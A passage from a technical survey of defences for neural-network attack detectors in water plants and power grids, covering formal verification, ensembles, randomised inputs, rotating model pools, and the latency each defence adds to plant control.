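The proofs also influenced the choice of dispatch for the simulated grid. The cheapest dispatch that the classifier labeled stable had unstable points nearby. Shifting about 26 megawatts from one generator to another gave a dispatch that passed verification and cost $22 more, on a total of about $19,000.

The study closest to security is Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*. They trained a network to respond to attacks by disconnecting loads or generators, and verified it before use, which took 20 minutes. However, the attack detector in their system is a separate component that compares measurements with a physical model of each generator, and the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't show that the grid frequency stays safe, because their algorithm compares the network's outputs, which are protection commands, with a set of unsafe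 frequencies. Showing this would require a proven model of how the grid reacts to those commands.

Two papers come closer to the detectors used in plants. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (2021) bounds a network's predictions from noisy measurements and uses the bounds to detect faults. This addresses false alarms from bounded noise, but not an attacker who makes a fault look normal. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) applies a general verification tool to autoencoders, the type of network used in reconstruction-based detectors.

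Such a detector's score would complicate the proof because mean squared error isn't piecewise linear. Standard solvers can still minimize the score to rule out hidden attacks, but maximizing it to rule out false alarms is much harder. A detector that uses the largest error on any channel, like Kravchik and Shabtai's, would avoid this difficulty.

### Networks that read time series

Forecasting detectors often use recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next. A verifier can unroll a recurrent network into an ordinary network with a layer for each step. At one step per second, a recurrent network with 100 units that reads 12 seconds of data unrolls to 1,200 units, three times as many as the largest network that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis verified. Many recurrent networks also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and mixed-integer programming can't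 represent those functions exactly.

Small errors in the bounds also grow as they pass through the memory. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reduces this growth by splitting intervals at the time steps that most affect the result. On image and pen-stroke data, this method verified more cases than methods without splitting. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) extends interval bounds to recurrent models that read inputs of any length. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the tool used on the autoencoders. The tool can now verify time-series networks whose input length varies within limits, and networks that approximate power-flow calculations. Where an exact proof would take too long, it uses sampling, which gives a probabilistic guarantee.

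*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) is the work closest to a water plant. Its recurrent networks predict the levels in a simulated system of tanks. Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute a number *L* such that changing the inputs by *d* in L2 norm changes the prediction by at most *L* × *d*. For short sequences, *L* was about 1% above the largest sensitivity they could find by searching, and for longer ones it was about 30% above.

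A forecasting detector could use *L*, but *L* limits only how far an attacker can move the forecast. If *L* is 0.5 and the attacker changes the past readings by 0.1 in total, the forecast moves by at most 0.05. The detector then compares the forecast with the current reading, which the attacker may be able to set to any value.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies only to the region it covers, and the verifier often finds a counterexample when the region is larger. If the region in the three-channel example allows any tank level, it includes the attacker's false reading of 0.55, and the verifier will find a counterexample.

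Erba and colleagues used a search to find how few falsified channels can hide attacks on WADI. A verifier could determine the exact minimum for a given attack and show which PLCs an engineer should protect first.

A proof also covers only the network's output, which may be wrong about the plant. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis proved that their sparse 9-bus network labels every operating point as safe if no input exceeds 32.7% of its range. In their simulations, the safe region ends at 31.7%, so the network labels some unsafe points between the two limits as safe. The 31.7% figure is also approximate, because their labels come from a simplified power-flow model that ignores losses. Stiasny and colleagues use verification to find weak regions like this one, simulate more points there and retrain the network.

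The verifier may also be wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change a result. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A proof that assumes one order may therefore not hold for the software in the plant, which may use another.

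Rounding can also cause a certifier to give a false guarantee. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with two tiny weights whose label changes as its input passes zero. An existing certifier rounded the network's sensitivity down to 0, wrongly implying that no change to the input could affect the label. The paper presents a replacement certifier with a proof that its code is correct.

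Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on 225 problems with known answers. Several verifiers returned counterexamples that didn't exist, mostly because of rounding when a real one lay just outside the region being checked. Such errors waste an engineer's time but don't create false confidence. On a separate set of problems that did have counterexamples, one popular verifier wrongly certified networks as robust because of a bug, since fixed, in how it handled "A or B" conditions. Alarm rules often have this form, for example "any sensor's error exceeds its limit", so it would be sensible to check a plant's proof with two independent verifiers.

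Verifiers also fail to solve many problems in a practical time. For one set of 14 problems, Troxell and colleagues built networks from pairs of units that can't both be off, a dependence that simple bounds miss. Four verifiers could process these networks. With ten minutes per problem, they solved 14, 13, 6 and 2. On 90 standard handwritten-digit problems with a limit of six minutes, the five verifiers each solved between 35 and 47.

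### Proof in advance or for each reading

An engineer can complete the proof before the detector goes into service, as Maiti and Dey did, so it doesn't slow detection. The proof covers only regions chosen in advance, and a live reading may fall outside them. Regions defined by a rule would be more useful than small boxes around recorded readings. For instance, the engineer could try to prove that the alarm sounds whenever the level is above 0.9, the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, whatever the other channels report. This would protect against an attacker who controls only those other channels, but not against one who falsifies the level. The engineer would have to repeat the proof after each retraining because the weights change.

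The alternative is to verify the region around each new reading as it arrives. Su and Zhao's procedure took 0.2 seconds per operating point on average, which would fit into SWaT's one-second cycle. But readings near the decision boundary tend to take the longest, and an attacker trying to avoid an alarm would aim for that boundary. A live verifier therefore needs a time limit and a rule for handling "unknown" results. An attacker could exploit that rule, just as they could exploit a rule for abstentions in randomized smoothing.

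## Do ensembles, model pools and randomised inputs protect better than a single detector?

Ensembles, model pools and randomised inputs protect better than a single detector against an attacker who has studied only one model or one random setting. Researchers have barely tested them against an attacker who works on all the models or settings at once. An ensemble combines the outputs of several detectors, a model pool is a set of detectors that the operator replaces over time, and randomised inputs make a single detector behave slightly differently on each reading. All three rely on the idea that a change designed to fool one model or setting may fail on another.

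### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a plant runs three detectors, each of which misses 10% of disguised attacks. If their misses are independent, a majority vote fails only when at least two of them miss the same attack, which happens with probability

$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028 .$$

If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. The vote misses 5.8% if half of each detector's misses come from a shared blind spot, so that 5% of attacks fool all three, and only the other misses are independent.

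| How the detectors' misses overlap | One detector | Majority of three | Any one of three can raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

No voting rule can get below the shared part, so the benefit of extra detectors depends on how different they are.

Detectors' errors are also unlikely to be independent under attack, because the attacker picks changes that fool a detector. An attack transfers if it was designed against one model and also fools another. Suppose the attacker designs every attack against detector A and always fools it, and each attack independently has the same chance *t* of transferring to B and to C. A majority vote of the three fails if at least one of B and C is fooled, which has probability 1 − (1 − *t*)². That is 19% for a transfer rate of 10%, 75% for 50% and 99% for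 90%. At 50%, the vote is worse than B alone, which would miss only half of the attacks, because A is always fooled.

Plant detectors trained on the same normal data also share a blind spot. In the three-channel example, ten autoencoders that read the same channels would probably all accept the false tank level of 0.55. A rule checker is a more promising second detector because it works so differently from a neural network that each often catches changes designed to fool the other.

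### Plain ensembles against transferred attacks

Attacks designed to fool one ordinary detector can often fool others. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight attack methods to disguise malicious network traffic from one neural network, then tested the disguised traffic on 14 other models. The median success rate across these models was between 82% and 88% for PGD, FGSM and a third gradient method, but much lower for other methods.

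Alatawi then combined nine of the models that did best on clean traffic. The attacks evaded a majority vote 60% of the time, an average of the models' probabilities 55% of the time, and a model trained on their outputs 52% of the time. They evaded the individual models 56% of the time on average, according to the body of the paper (the abstract gives 41%), so combining the models barely helped. PGD evaded the plain ensembles 98% of the time.

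The choice of members helps to explain this. Seven of the nine members were built from decision trees, and another was the network that the attacks targeted. On a test set that included the disguised traffic, the ensembles had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on normal and malicious traffic) of 0.87, while one of their members, a gradient-boosting model called LGBM, reached 0.91 alone.

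An ensemble of adversarially trained LGBM models did far better, with an evasion rate of 3%. Seven of the eight attack methods never succeeded against it, and the eighth succeeded 27% of the time. On Alatawi's combined index of accuracy and resistance, which runs from 0 to 1, a single adversarially trained LGBM model scored 0.95 and the ensemble 0.98, so most of the improvement probably came from adversarial training and the choice of LGBM.

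The 3% applies to attacks very similar to those in the training data, because Alatawi used the same eight methods and the same target network to produce the training and test examples. A second classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which method had produced a disguised record, so each method leaves a recognisable trace. The ensemble may have learned those traces, which an attacker who used another method or targeted the ensemble itself would not necessarily leave.

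### Three defences that a grid study found wanting

Li and colleagues tested randomised inputs on the simulated 118-bus power grid, where their network caught 98.6% of undisguised false data. They produced 1,000 falsified sets for each of four attackers, who controlled 75, 80, 85 or 90 of the 186 measurements. Each attacker knew the network and disguised the false data while keeping it consistent with the grid's equations, with no limit on the size of the change. Without randomised inputs, the network caught between 0.9% and 18.9% of the disguised data.

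They then tried defensive distillation, a method from image recognition. An engineer trains one network as usual, records the probabilities it assigns to each label, and trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the hard labels. Small changes to the input then have less effect on the second network's output. A temperature setting controls how much the first network's probabilities are smoothed.

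| Measurements controlled | Recall, undefended | Recall, distilled | Recall, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9% to 3.9% | 1.0% to 38.9% | 5.9% to 15% |
| 80 | 10.9% to 18.9% | 5.9% to 57.9% | 43.1% to 47.2% |
| 85 | 3.9% to 7.0% | 0.4% to 49.0% | 61.0% to 63.9% |
| 90 | 3.9% to 12.9% | 3.9% to 41.9% | 62.2% to 69.3% |

The ranges for distillation cover eight temperatures, and the others cover three attack step sizes. Averaged over all settings, distillation raised recall from about 11% to 23% at the same step size. The highest recall, 57.9%, came at a temperature of 1, which applies no extra smoothing, and recall did not rise steadily with temperature. Much of the variation may therefore come from random differences between training runs. Li and colleagues attribute the weak result to the attacker's freedom to make larger changes.

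They argue against adversarial training mainly because it takes more computation. Every perturbed training example has to satisfy the grid's equations, and training took about 650 seconds instead of 10. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial training helped against single-step attacks but much less against attacks with many steps. Their own results support the method more than this argument suggests. Recall rose in every setting, eleven minutes of training is acceptable for a network of this size, and the attacks targeted the retrained network, unlike those in the retraining studies on the power-system testbed and SWaT. However, the attacks that still succeeded injected more false data. For the attacker with 90 measurements and the largest step, the average L2 size of the injected data rose from 178 to about 1,496.

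Li and colleagues trained a network to screen for disguised false data by telling it apart from ordinary false data, but the training did not converge. Both kinds satisfy the same grid equations, so disguised data is a special case of false data. This is a good reason to doubt that such a screen would work on a grid. However, the experiment left out genuine measurements, so it does not show that disguised data is indistinguishable from genuine data, and the partial success of adversarial training suggests that some disguised data can be distinguished from it.

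### Random padding

Li and colleagues' own defence adds zeros to the input at random. The operator chooses a length *P* greater than the number of measurements *m*, and the software places the measurements as one block somewhere within a list of *P* values and fills the rest with zeros. If the three readings (0.52, 0.60, 0.30) go into a list of five, there are three possible results:

- (0.52, 0.60, 0.30, 0, 0)
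- (0, 0.52, 0.60, 0.30, 0)
- (0, 0, 0.52, 0.60, 0.30)

The network trains on padded lists, so it learns to recognise falsified data in any position. In use, the software picks a new position at random for each set of measurements. Even an attacker who knows the network and the method cannot predict the next position.

There are *P* − *m* + 1 positions. If a disguise works in one position only, and the network catches it in all the others, the detection rate is

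$$1-\frac{1}{P-m+1}.$$

For 186 measurements, one added zero would give a detection rate of 50%, ten would give 91% and 99 would give 99%.

Recall under attack did rise sharply with the first one or two zeros, then more slowly, and it levelled off without following the formula. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to transfer between positions. A small extension of the formula shows why the curve should flatten. Let *N* be the number of positions and *t* the chance that a disguise designed for one position also works in another. Detection is then

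$$(1-t)\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

| Zeros added | Positions | Detection, no transfer | Detection, 20% transfer | Detection, 60% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 11 | 91% | 73% | 36% |
| 99 | 100 | 99% | 79% | 40% |

Adding zeros cannot raise detection above 1 − *t*, and an attacker who knows about the padding can try to raise *t* by designing one disguise for all the positions. If a disguise works in every position, detection falls to zero however long the list is. The ideal rate therefore describes an attacker who knows the network but ignores the padding, and so is not adaptive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise over several paddings. They expect this to take more work and to reduce the amount of false data the attacker can inject, but they did not test it.

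Randomness helps against attacks that have to last. A grid's SCADA system typically collects measurements every two to four seconds. Suppose a disguise works in 80% of the positions, and the attacker has to keep it up for a minute, or 15 sets of measurements at four-second intervals. If the position is chosen at random each time, the chance of avoiding every alarm is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. An attacker who needs only one false set to get through still succeeds 80% of the time.

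The defence also makes the detector less accurate on ordinary data. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 96%, and recall on undisguised false data fell from 98.6% to about 95%. Since half the data was genuine, these figures imply that false alarms rose from about 0.8% to about 3% of genuine sets. With one set every four seconds, that is an increase from roughly 170 to roughly 650 false alarms a day. Over a third of minutes without an attack would contain at least one false alarm, so operators could not treat a single alarm as proof of an attack, and the advantage against long attacks would shrink.

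*Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, trains on several random paddings of each sample to preserve accuracy when the list is long. It describes the loss of accuracy as negligible on grids of 14 to 300 buses. But its attacks consisted of different kinds of noise and were not optimised against the padded network, so it remains unclear how well the defence would hold against an attacker who optimises over all the paddings.

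### A pool of models that changes

An operator can also randomise the detector itself. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, build a pool of networks from one base model (this is not the Chen of the smoothing study). The base model learns from 5,000 genuine and 5,000 falsified sets of measurements. The operator then:

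1. Makes ten copies of the base model and changes every weight in each copy at random by up to 10%.
2. Retrains each copy to recover its accuracy, using false data of a different typical size for each one, so that the copies end up with different decision boundaries.
3. Retrains some of the copies again with adversarial training.
4. Puts all ten into service and raises an alarm by majority vote.
5. Replaces the whole pool at regular intervals.

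Because adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary data, the operator applies it to only part of the pool. Chen and colleagues measure the pool's diversity by the average transfer rate between its members. Transfer fell and recall rose as they added models, and the benefit of adversarial training levelled off once they had applied it to about six of the ten models.

On a 14-bus grid, a pool of ten models, six of them adversarially trained, caught 94.2% of the disguised attacks. Four fixed defences, including distillation and two forms of adversarial training, caught none on any of three grids. These results are not directly comparable because the attackers had different knowledge. The attacker could see each fixed defence's current parameters and design attacks directly against it. For the pool, Chen and colleagues designed the attacks against the base model, which is not in the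 pool. So the 94.2% measures how badly attacks on the base model transfer to its retrained copies. The study includes no test against an attacker who knows all ten members and tries to fool five or six of them together.

Adversarial training also gave different results in the two grid studies. In Li and colleagues' test, the adversarially trained network caught up to 69.3% of the disguised attacks, but the one in the later study caught none. The grids, networks and attacks all differ, and the later attack searches for the smallest change that evades detection, using up to 1,000 steps per sample. If this stronger search explains the difference, it would probably also lower the recall of random padding, which has been tested only against the earlier attack.

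The operator can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date by changing the grid. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust their reactance, a property that affects how power divides between lines. Adjusting it changes the matrix **H**, so false data that fitted the old grid leaves a residual on the new one. Moving away from the cheapest settings raises the cost of running the grid. Below, the size of a change is the smallest angle, in radians, between the sets of measurements possible before and after it.

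| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Recall on disguised attacks | Time to build | Extra running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, six adversarially trained | 94.2% | 3,832 seconds | none |
| Grid change of 0.15 alone | 9% | none | 0.1% |
| Grid change of 0.4 alone | over 99% | none | 1.6% |
| Grid change of 0.35 and ten models, none adversarially trained | over 99% | 1,092 seconds | 0.96% |
| Grid change of 0.15 and ten models, one adversarially trained | over 99% | 1,551 seconds | 0.1% |

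The last row is the strongest result for a moving defence, because neither a small grid change nor the pool alone comes close to it. This result still assumes that the attacker uses the old **H** and the old base model. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the grid before an attacker can learn the new settings, and cite an earlier estimate that changes every few hours are enough.

The paper doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate for the combined defence, which was over 99% accurate on a mixture of genuine measurements and undisguised false data. If half the mixture was genuine, up to 2% of genuine measurement sets could still cause a false alarm, or about 430 a day at one set every four seconds.

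### When to replace the pool

The recipe for the pool comes from image recognition. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, replace their pool after a fixed number of queries, because an attacker who can keep sending inputs will eventually learn how its members behave. In their experiments, a pool of ten models lasted for 1,000 queries. New pools wait in a queue, and the queue must last longer than the time needed to build another:

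$$K\times Q\times T_q>T_n,$$

where *K* is the number of pools waiting, *Q* the number of queries each one serves, *T_q* the time per query and *T_n* the time to build a pool.

Based on Chen and colleagues' timings for the 118-bus grid, a pool with six adversarially trained members would take 2,826 + 6 × 783 = 7,524 seconds to build. With one pool waiting and one set of measurements every four seconds, each pool would have to stay in use for at least 1,881 sets, or a little over two hours. The pool could therefore be replaced every few hours, but replacing it every hour would require more or faster computers.

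The case for constantly replacing detectors is that power grids run continuously, so an intruder can watch a fixed detector for a long time and design an attack around it. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* and recommend combining a model pool with changes to the grid. Chen and Lakshminarayana, who co-wrote the report, also developed the pool described above, so this is not an independent endorsement.

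Replacing the model pool protects well against an intruder who copied the models once and then lost access, but much less against one who stays on the machine that stores them, because that intruder can copy each new pool as it arrives.

The rule for combining the members' answers also matters. Amich and colleagues first use a separate check to send unusual inputs to the adversarially trained members and ordinary inputs to the rest. They then take the answer of the most confident model. They avoid a majority vote because the adversarially trained members are less accurate on ordinary inputs. Relying on the most confident model would be risky in a plant, because an attacker who gets past the check needs only one model to classify the data as normal with very high confidence. A majority vote forces the attacker to fool about half the pool. A certified group vote goes further by giving each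 member different channels, which limits how many votes a captured sensor can change.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Voting discards information about how much the models disagree. A disguised attack may fool some models and not others, so an unusual split could be a sign of tampering. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) builds a defence for network traffic on this idea. Six models, from a decision tree to a neural network, classify each record. The system computes a suspicion score from the uncertainty of their combined prediction, their disagreement, and the record's distance from normal traffic. It weights these signals differently for different kinds of attack, and gives more weight to the models that do best against the suspected kind.

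Against seven non-adaptive attacks, AMDS averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for a plain vote of the same six classifiers and 80.3% for an adversarially trained ensemble. The gain came entirely from two attacks that shift the data without using gradients. On one of these, which adds random noise to every feature, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. AMDS was on average 1.6 percentage points worse than the plain vote on the five gradient attacks and 2 points worse on clean traffic. On a second dataset, AMDS scored 52.7%, compared with 52.9% for the plain ensemble.

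The plain ensemble also did better under both adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how AMDS worked and tried to keep the suspicion score low:

| Attack | Plain vote of six | AMDS | Share of records the suspicion score flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, not adaptive | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Adaptive, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive, starting from FGSM | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

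Olukola and Rahimi emphasise that AMDS stayed 94.4% accurate under the stronger adaptive attack. But the plain ensemble was more accurate under both adaptive attacks than under ordinary FGSM, so these attacks were too weak to test either system. More worryingly, the suspicion score flagged only 3% to 5% of the adaptive records (last column) at a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean ones, so it was less likely to flag a disguised attack than ordinary traffic.

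Disagreement may still be useful in a plant, but this study does not support relying on it against an informed attacker. A threshold that flags 10% of normal data would also cause 8,640 false alarms a day at one decision per second.

### What the extra models cost

Running more models this small takes very little time. On the 118-bus grid, Chen and colleagues' pool of ten took about 0.09 milliseconds per set of measurements, compared with 0.02 for one network. Padding needs only one pass through a slightly larger network. AMDS took 0.16 milliseconds per record. Adding a router to skip the slower steps for easy records raised this to 0.20, because the routing took longer than the steps it avoided.

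Model pools also need little storage. The network for the 118-bus grid has about 750,000 weights, or 3 megabytes at four bytes each, so a pool of ten needs 30 megabytes and a second pool in the queue needs another 30.

A pool takes more work to train and maintain than a single detector. For the 14-bus grid, the best pool took over an hour to build, while adapting a single detector to a changed grid took 19 seconds. After every change in the plant or grid, the operator has to retrain, test and approve ten models instead of one. If the pool changes every few hours, nobody can check each new version by hand, so the operator needs automatic tests that reject a bad pool before it goes into service.

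As with groups of channels, a more sensitive voting rule causes more false alarms. Letting any one detector raise the alarm gives the best chance of catching an attack that transfers poorly between detectors, but three detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of normal seconds could together cause up to 259 false alarms a day.

A majority vote removes most false alarms only if the detectors err independently, and they often make the same errors on normal data. Shi and colleagues compared five detectors. On SWaT's later recordings, four of them scored so many normal moments above the threshold that a majority vote of the five would have flagged at least 56% of normal operation as an attack, however their errors overlapped.

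## How much delay does each defence add, and how much can a plant bear?

Most of the defences add at most a few milliseconds to each decision, which is no problem for a detector that receives new data every second. The main exception is randomized smoothing, which can take a fifth of a second with 1,000 passes and is far too slow for the fastest grid sensors. However, computation is usually a small part of the time between the start of an attack and the alarm, because most detectors first need many seconds of evidence. A defence that forces the engineer to raise the alarm threshold can therefore delay the alarm by much more than its computation time.

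### How often new data arrive

Control systems run at very different speeds. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, puts the cycle times of control loops anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. (Operational technology is a broader term that covers industrial control systems and similar equipment.)

Grid operators collect SCADA data every few seconds. Two US operators give intervals of 2 to 4 seconds (Bonneville Power Administration, *BPA leads the nation with its use of synchrophasor technology*, 2016) and 2 to 10 seconds (PJM, *Synchrophasor Technology*). NASPI (2020), a North American industry group for grid measurement, gives 4 to 6 seconds. In one of NIST's examples, a control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. SWaT logs data every second, more often than most of these systems.

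Phasor measurement units, grid sensors that record voltage and current with precisely synchronised time stamps, are much faster. According to NASPI, they take 6 to 60 samples a second, and most send at least 30. At 60 a second, a detector receives a new reading every 16.7 milliseconds. Bonneville lists units that reach 120 a second, which halves that time.

Protection equipment, which opens breakers when a fault occurs, leaves the least time for a defence to run. Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues explain that the communications standard IEC 61850-5 sets a transmission time of 3 milliseconds for the fastest protection messages. If a detector had to approve such a message before delivery, its processing time and the network delay would together have to fit within those 3 milliseconds.

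### Detectors inside and outside the control path

A detector outside the control path works on a copy of the data, usually from the historian or the network, so an extra half second of delay doesn't affect the pumps and valves. But the detector still has to process data as fast as they arrive. Suppose it needs 1.2 seconds for each reading and a new reading arrives every second. After an hour it has processed 3,000 of 3,600 readings, and any alarm it raises is about ten minutes late. The engineer would have to skip readings or run two copies of the detector side by side.

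A detector inside the control path must approve each reading or command before it reaches its destination, so any delay in the detector also delays control of the plant. Kelly and Chamon (2025) warn in *Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* that delays beyond 1 to 10 milliseconds may affect safety in control networks. Their detector, designed for the link between sensors and controllers in power electronics, took less than a millisecond, though only in simulation.

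Water plants can tolerate more delay. SWaT's PLCs read their inputs every 500 milliseconds, and a command that misses one reading has to wait for the next. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows control traffic 50 milliseconds of delay, a tenth of the cycle.

BALLAST keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's devices so that an intruder can't map them. It uses a neural network to forecast the physical process and blocks any address change that might push the plant outside its safe range. Although BALLAST doesn't detect attacks, its tests are relevant to detectors because they measured what happens to a process when a security measure disturbs control traffic.

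The tests simulated SWaT, with 50 runs of 30 minutes for each method. An earlier system that changed addresses without accounting for the process lost 5.9% of packets, and the water's acidity left its permitted range five times. BALLAST lost 0.08% of packets, and the acidity stayed within range. The difference in how often the acidity left its range could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the acidity also strayed much further from its target under the earlier system, with a mean squared error of 0.92 compared with 0.048 under BALLAST.

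The timing of a disturbance mattered more than its size. A version of BALLAST without its gradual switch between addresses lost 11.3% of packets, nearly twice as many as the earlier system, but its error rose only to 0.055 because the forecast kept the losses away from moments when they could do harm. A lost command does the most damage while a valve or pump is changing state, because the device then stays in the wrong position for a full cycle.

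An in-path detector should have a predictable worst-case delay as well as a low average delay. This counts against verifying each reading as it arrives, because verification time varies and tends to be longest for readings near the decision boundary.

### The computing time of each defence

Suppose one pass of a detector takes 0.2 milliseconds and the computer runs the passes one after another. The table compares the total time with a one-second data interval, as on SWaT, and with the 16.7-millisecond interval of a fast grid sensor.

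| Defence | Passes | Time per decision | Share of 1 second | Share of 16.7 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or adversarial training | 1 | 0.2 ms | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Ensemble of ten detectors | 10 | 2 ms | 0.2% | 12% |
| Vote of 17 channel groups | 17 at most | 3.4 ms | 0.34% | 20% |
| Cleaning by projection, 20 steps | about 21 | 4.2 ms | 0.42% | 25% |
| Smoothing, 100 passes | 100 | 20 ms | 2% | 120% |
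| Smoothing, 1,000 passes | 1,000 | 200 ms | 20% | 12 times the interval |
| Smoothing, 10,000 passes | 10,000 | 2 s | 200% | 120 times the interval |

The delay listed for channel groups is an upper limit, because each group's model is smaller than a full detector. The delay for projection is based on the assumption that each adjustment of the code takes about as long as one full pass. A rule checker would take less time than any defence in the table, and a proof completed before the detector is put into use adds no delay.

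Smoothing is the only defence that has trouble fitting within either interval. At 0.2 milliseconds each, 83 passes fit into 16.7 milliseconds. With noise of 0.5, 83 passes could prove a radius of at most 0.70, compared with 1.23 for 1,000 passes. An engineer could instead smooth only some readings, for example one every quarter of a second, but the readings in between would have no guarantee.

The assumed 0.2 milliseconds is realistic for some detectors and too high for others. Chen and colleagues' network for the 118-bus grid needed 0.02 milliseconds per pass, so 1,000 passes would take 20 milliseconds, still slightly too long for the fast sensor. BALLAST's forecasting network, which has three recurrent layers of 128 units and reads 50 seconds of data from up to 13 channels, is closer to the assumption.

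### Batching, memory and plant hardware

Running many inputs through a network together, or batching, takes less time than running them one by one. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, BALLAST's network took 11.7 milliseconds for the first window and about 3 milliseconds for each additional window in the same batch. Batching suits smoothing because the noisy copies don't depend on one another. It suits ensembles less because each member has different weights. It doesn't speed up projection or diffusion-based cleaning for a single reading, because each step depends on the previous one's result.

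Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues timed batches of 32 windows on several machines. The last column gives an estimate of the delay from smoothing, based on their timings and assuming that 32 such batches (1,024 noisy copies) run one after another.

| Hardware | One batch of 32 windows | 1,024 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, graphics processor | 6.06 ms | 0.19 s |
| Workstation, one processor core | 8.67 ms | 0.28 s |
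| Raspberry Pi 5, one processor core | 105.2 ms | 3.4 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, one processor core | 165.4 ms | 5.3 s |

The same defence fits into SWaT's one-second interval on the first two machines but takes far longer on the other two. Using all four of the Pi's cores would cut its time to about 0.85 seconds at best, leaving almost no room for other work. The graphics processor could probably take less than 0.19 seconds with larger batches, since its time per batch hardly depends on batch size. For a small computer next to the plant, adding a modest graphics processor may therefore reduce the delay more than any change to the algorithm.

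The copies need little memory. A 50-second window of SWaT data takes about 10 kilobytes, so 1,000 copies take about 10 megabytes. The network's intermediate results need more, but the total should still fit easily on any of these machines.

Some modern PLCs can run lightweight trained models for local anomaly detection, but many plants rely on older equipment, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries. A PLC may be able to run a single pass of such a model but not 1,000.

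The forecasting network is only part of the load that a security system adds. On the workstation, BALLAST used 52.1% of one core on average, with a peak of 78.4%, compared with an average of 12.3% without any defence. Memory use rose from 180 to 610 megabytes. The forecasting network accounted for only 5.2 percentage points of the processor load. The rest came from checking the data for consistency, handling network packets and updating the rules that route them, so timing the forecasting network alone would have missed most of the load.

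That share grows on weaker hardware. BALLAST runs six networks, one for each stage of the plant, and each processes a batch of 32 windows every second. This takes 52 milliseconds of each second on the workstation, but would take 992 milliseconds on a single Jetson processor core, leaving only 8 milliseconds for the other tasks.

### A language model as detector

A large language model can also classify control traffic, but it takes far longer than a small neural network. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label messages in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, as normal or critical. The median response took 0.91 seconds, and 99% took less than 1.51 seconds. These figures exclude responses slower than 1.585 seconds, which the team discarded as outliers,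 so the slowest responses in practice would take longer.

Keeping up with a plant's traffic would be a bigger problem than the delay. BALLAST's simulated plant carried about 110,000 legitimate Modbus flows in half an hour, or 61 a second. If the language model judged one message from each flow, about 56 requests would be in progress at once. This would cost roughly $2,200 to $7,500 a day at the prices Kong and colleagues used, $0.42 to $1.42 per 1,000 messages.

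On one dataset, the language model recognised 96% of critical messages, compared with 88% for a gradient boosting classifier. On the other dataset, it was less accurate overall (98.2% against 99.9%). Kong and colleagues propose using it to help analysts rather than to block traffic, and a response time of a second suits that role. An engineer could reduce the delay by having a fast detector pass on only suspicious messages, but an attack that evaded the fast detector would then never reach the language model.

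### Waiting for evidence

Even a detector that computes instantly needs time to recognise an attack, partly because it has to wait for data. If the SCADA system polls every 4 seconds, a change can go unrecorded for up to 4 seconds, and with polling every 60 seconds, for up to a minute.

The detector then has to gather enough evidence. A window of 50 samples at one sample a second covers 50 seconds. When an attack starts, the newest sample shows it, but the other 49 still show normal operation. The delay before the alarm depends on how the detector combines all 50 samples.

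In the three-channel example, the average error was 0.0003 in normal operation and 0.0085 under an unconcealed attack, and the alarm threshold was 0.002. If the detector averages the error over 50 seconds, then after *k* seconds of the attack its score is

$$\frac{0.0085\,k+0.0003\,(50-k)}{50}.$$

This first exceeds 0.002 when *k* is 11, so the alarm sounds after 11 seconds. Smoothing with 1,000 passes would add 0.2 seconds of computing time, less than 2% of that delay.

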